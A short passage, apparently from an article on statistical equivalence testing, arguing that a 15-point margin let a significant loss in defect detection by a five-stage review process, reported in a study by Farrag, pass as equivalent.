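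But a limit of 15 points can also let a real loss pass as equivalence. Farrag found that a five-stage review process caught 7.8 points fewer defects than a single reviewer, after adjusting for matching errors. The difference was statistically significant, yet it passed the equivalence test. A third of the defects were ones that neither could normally detect without the conversation. When Farrag excluded those, the gap grew to 11.2 points and no longer passed the test.
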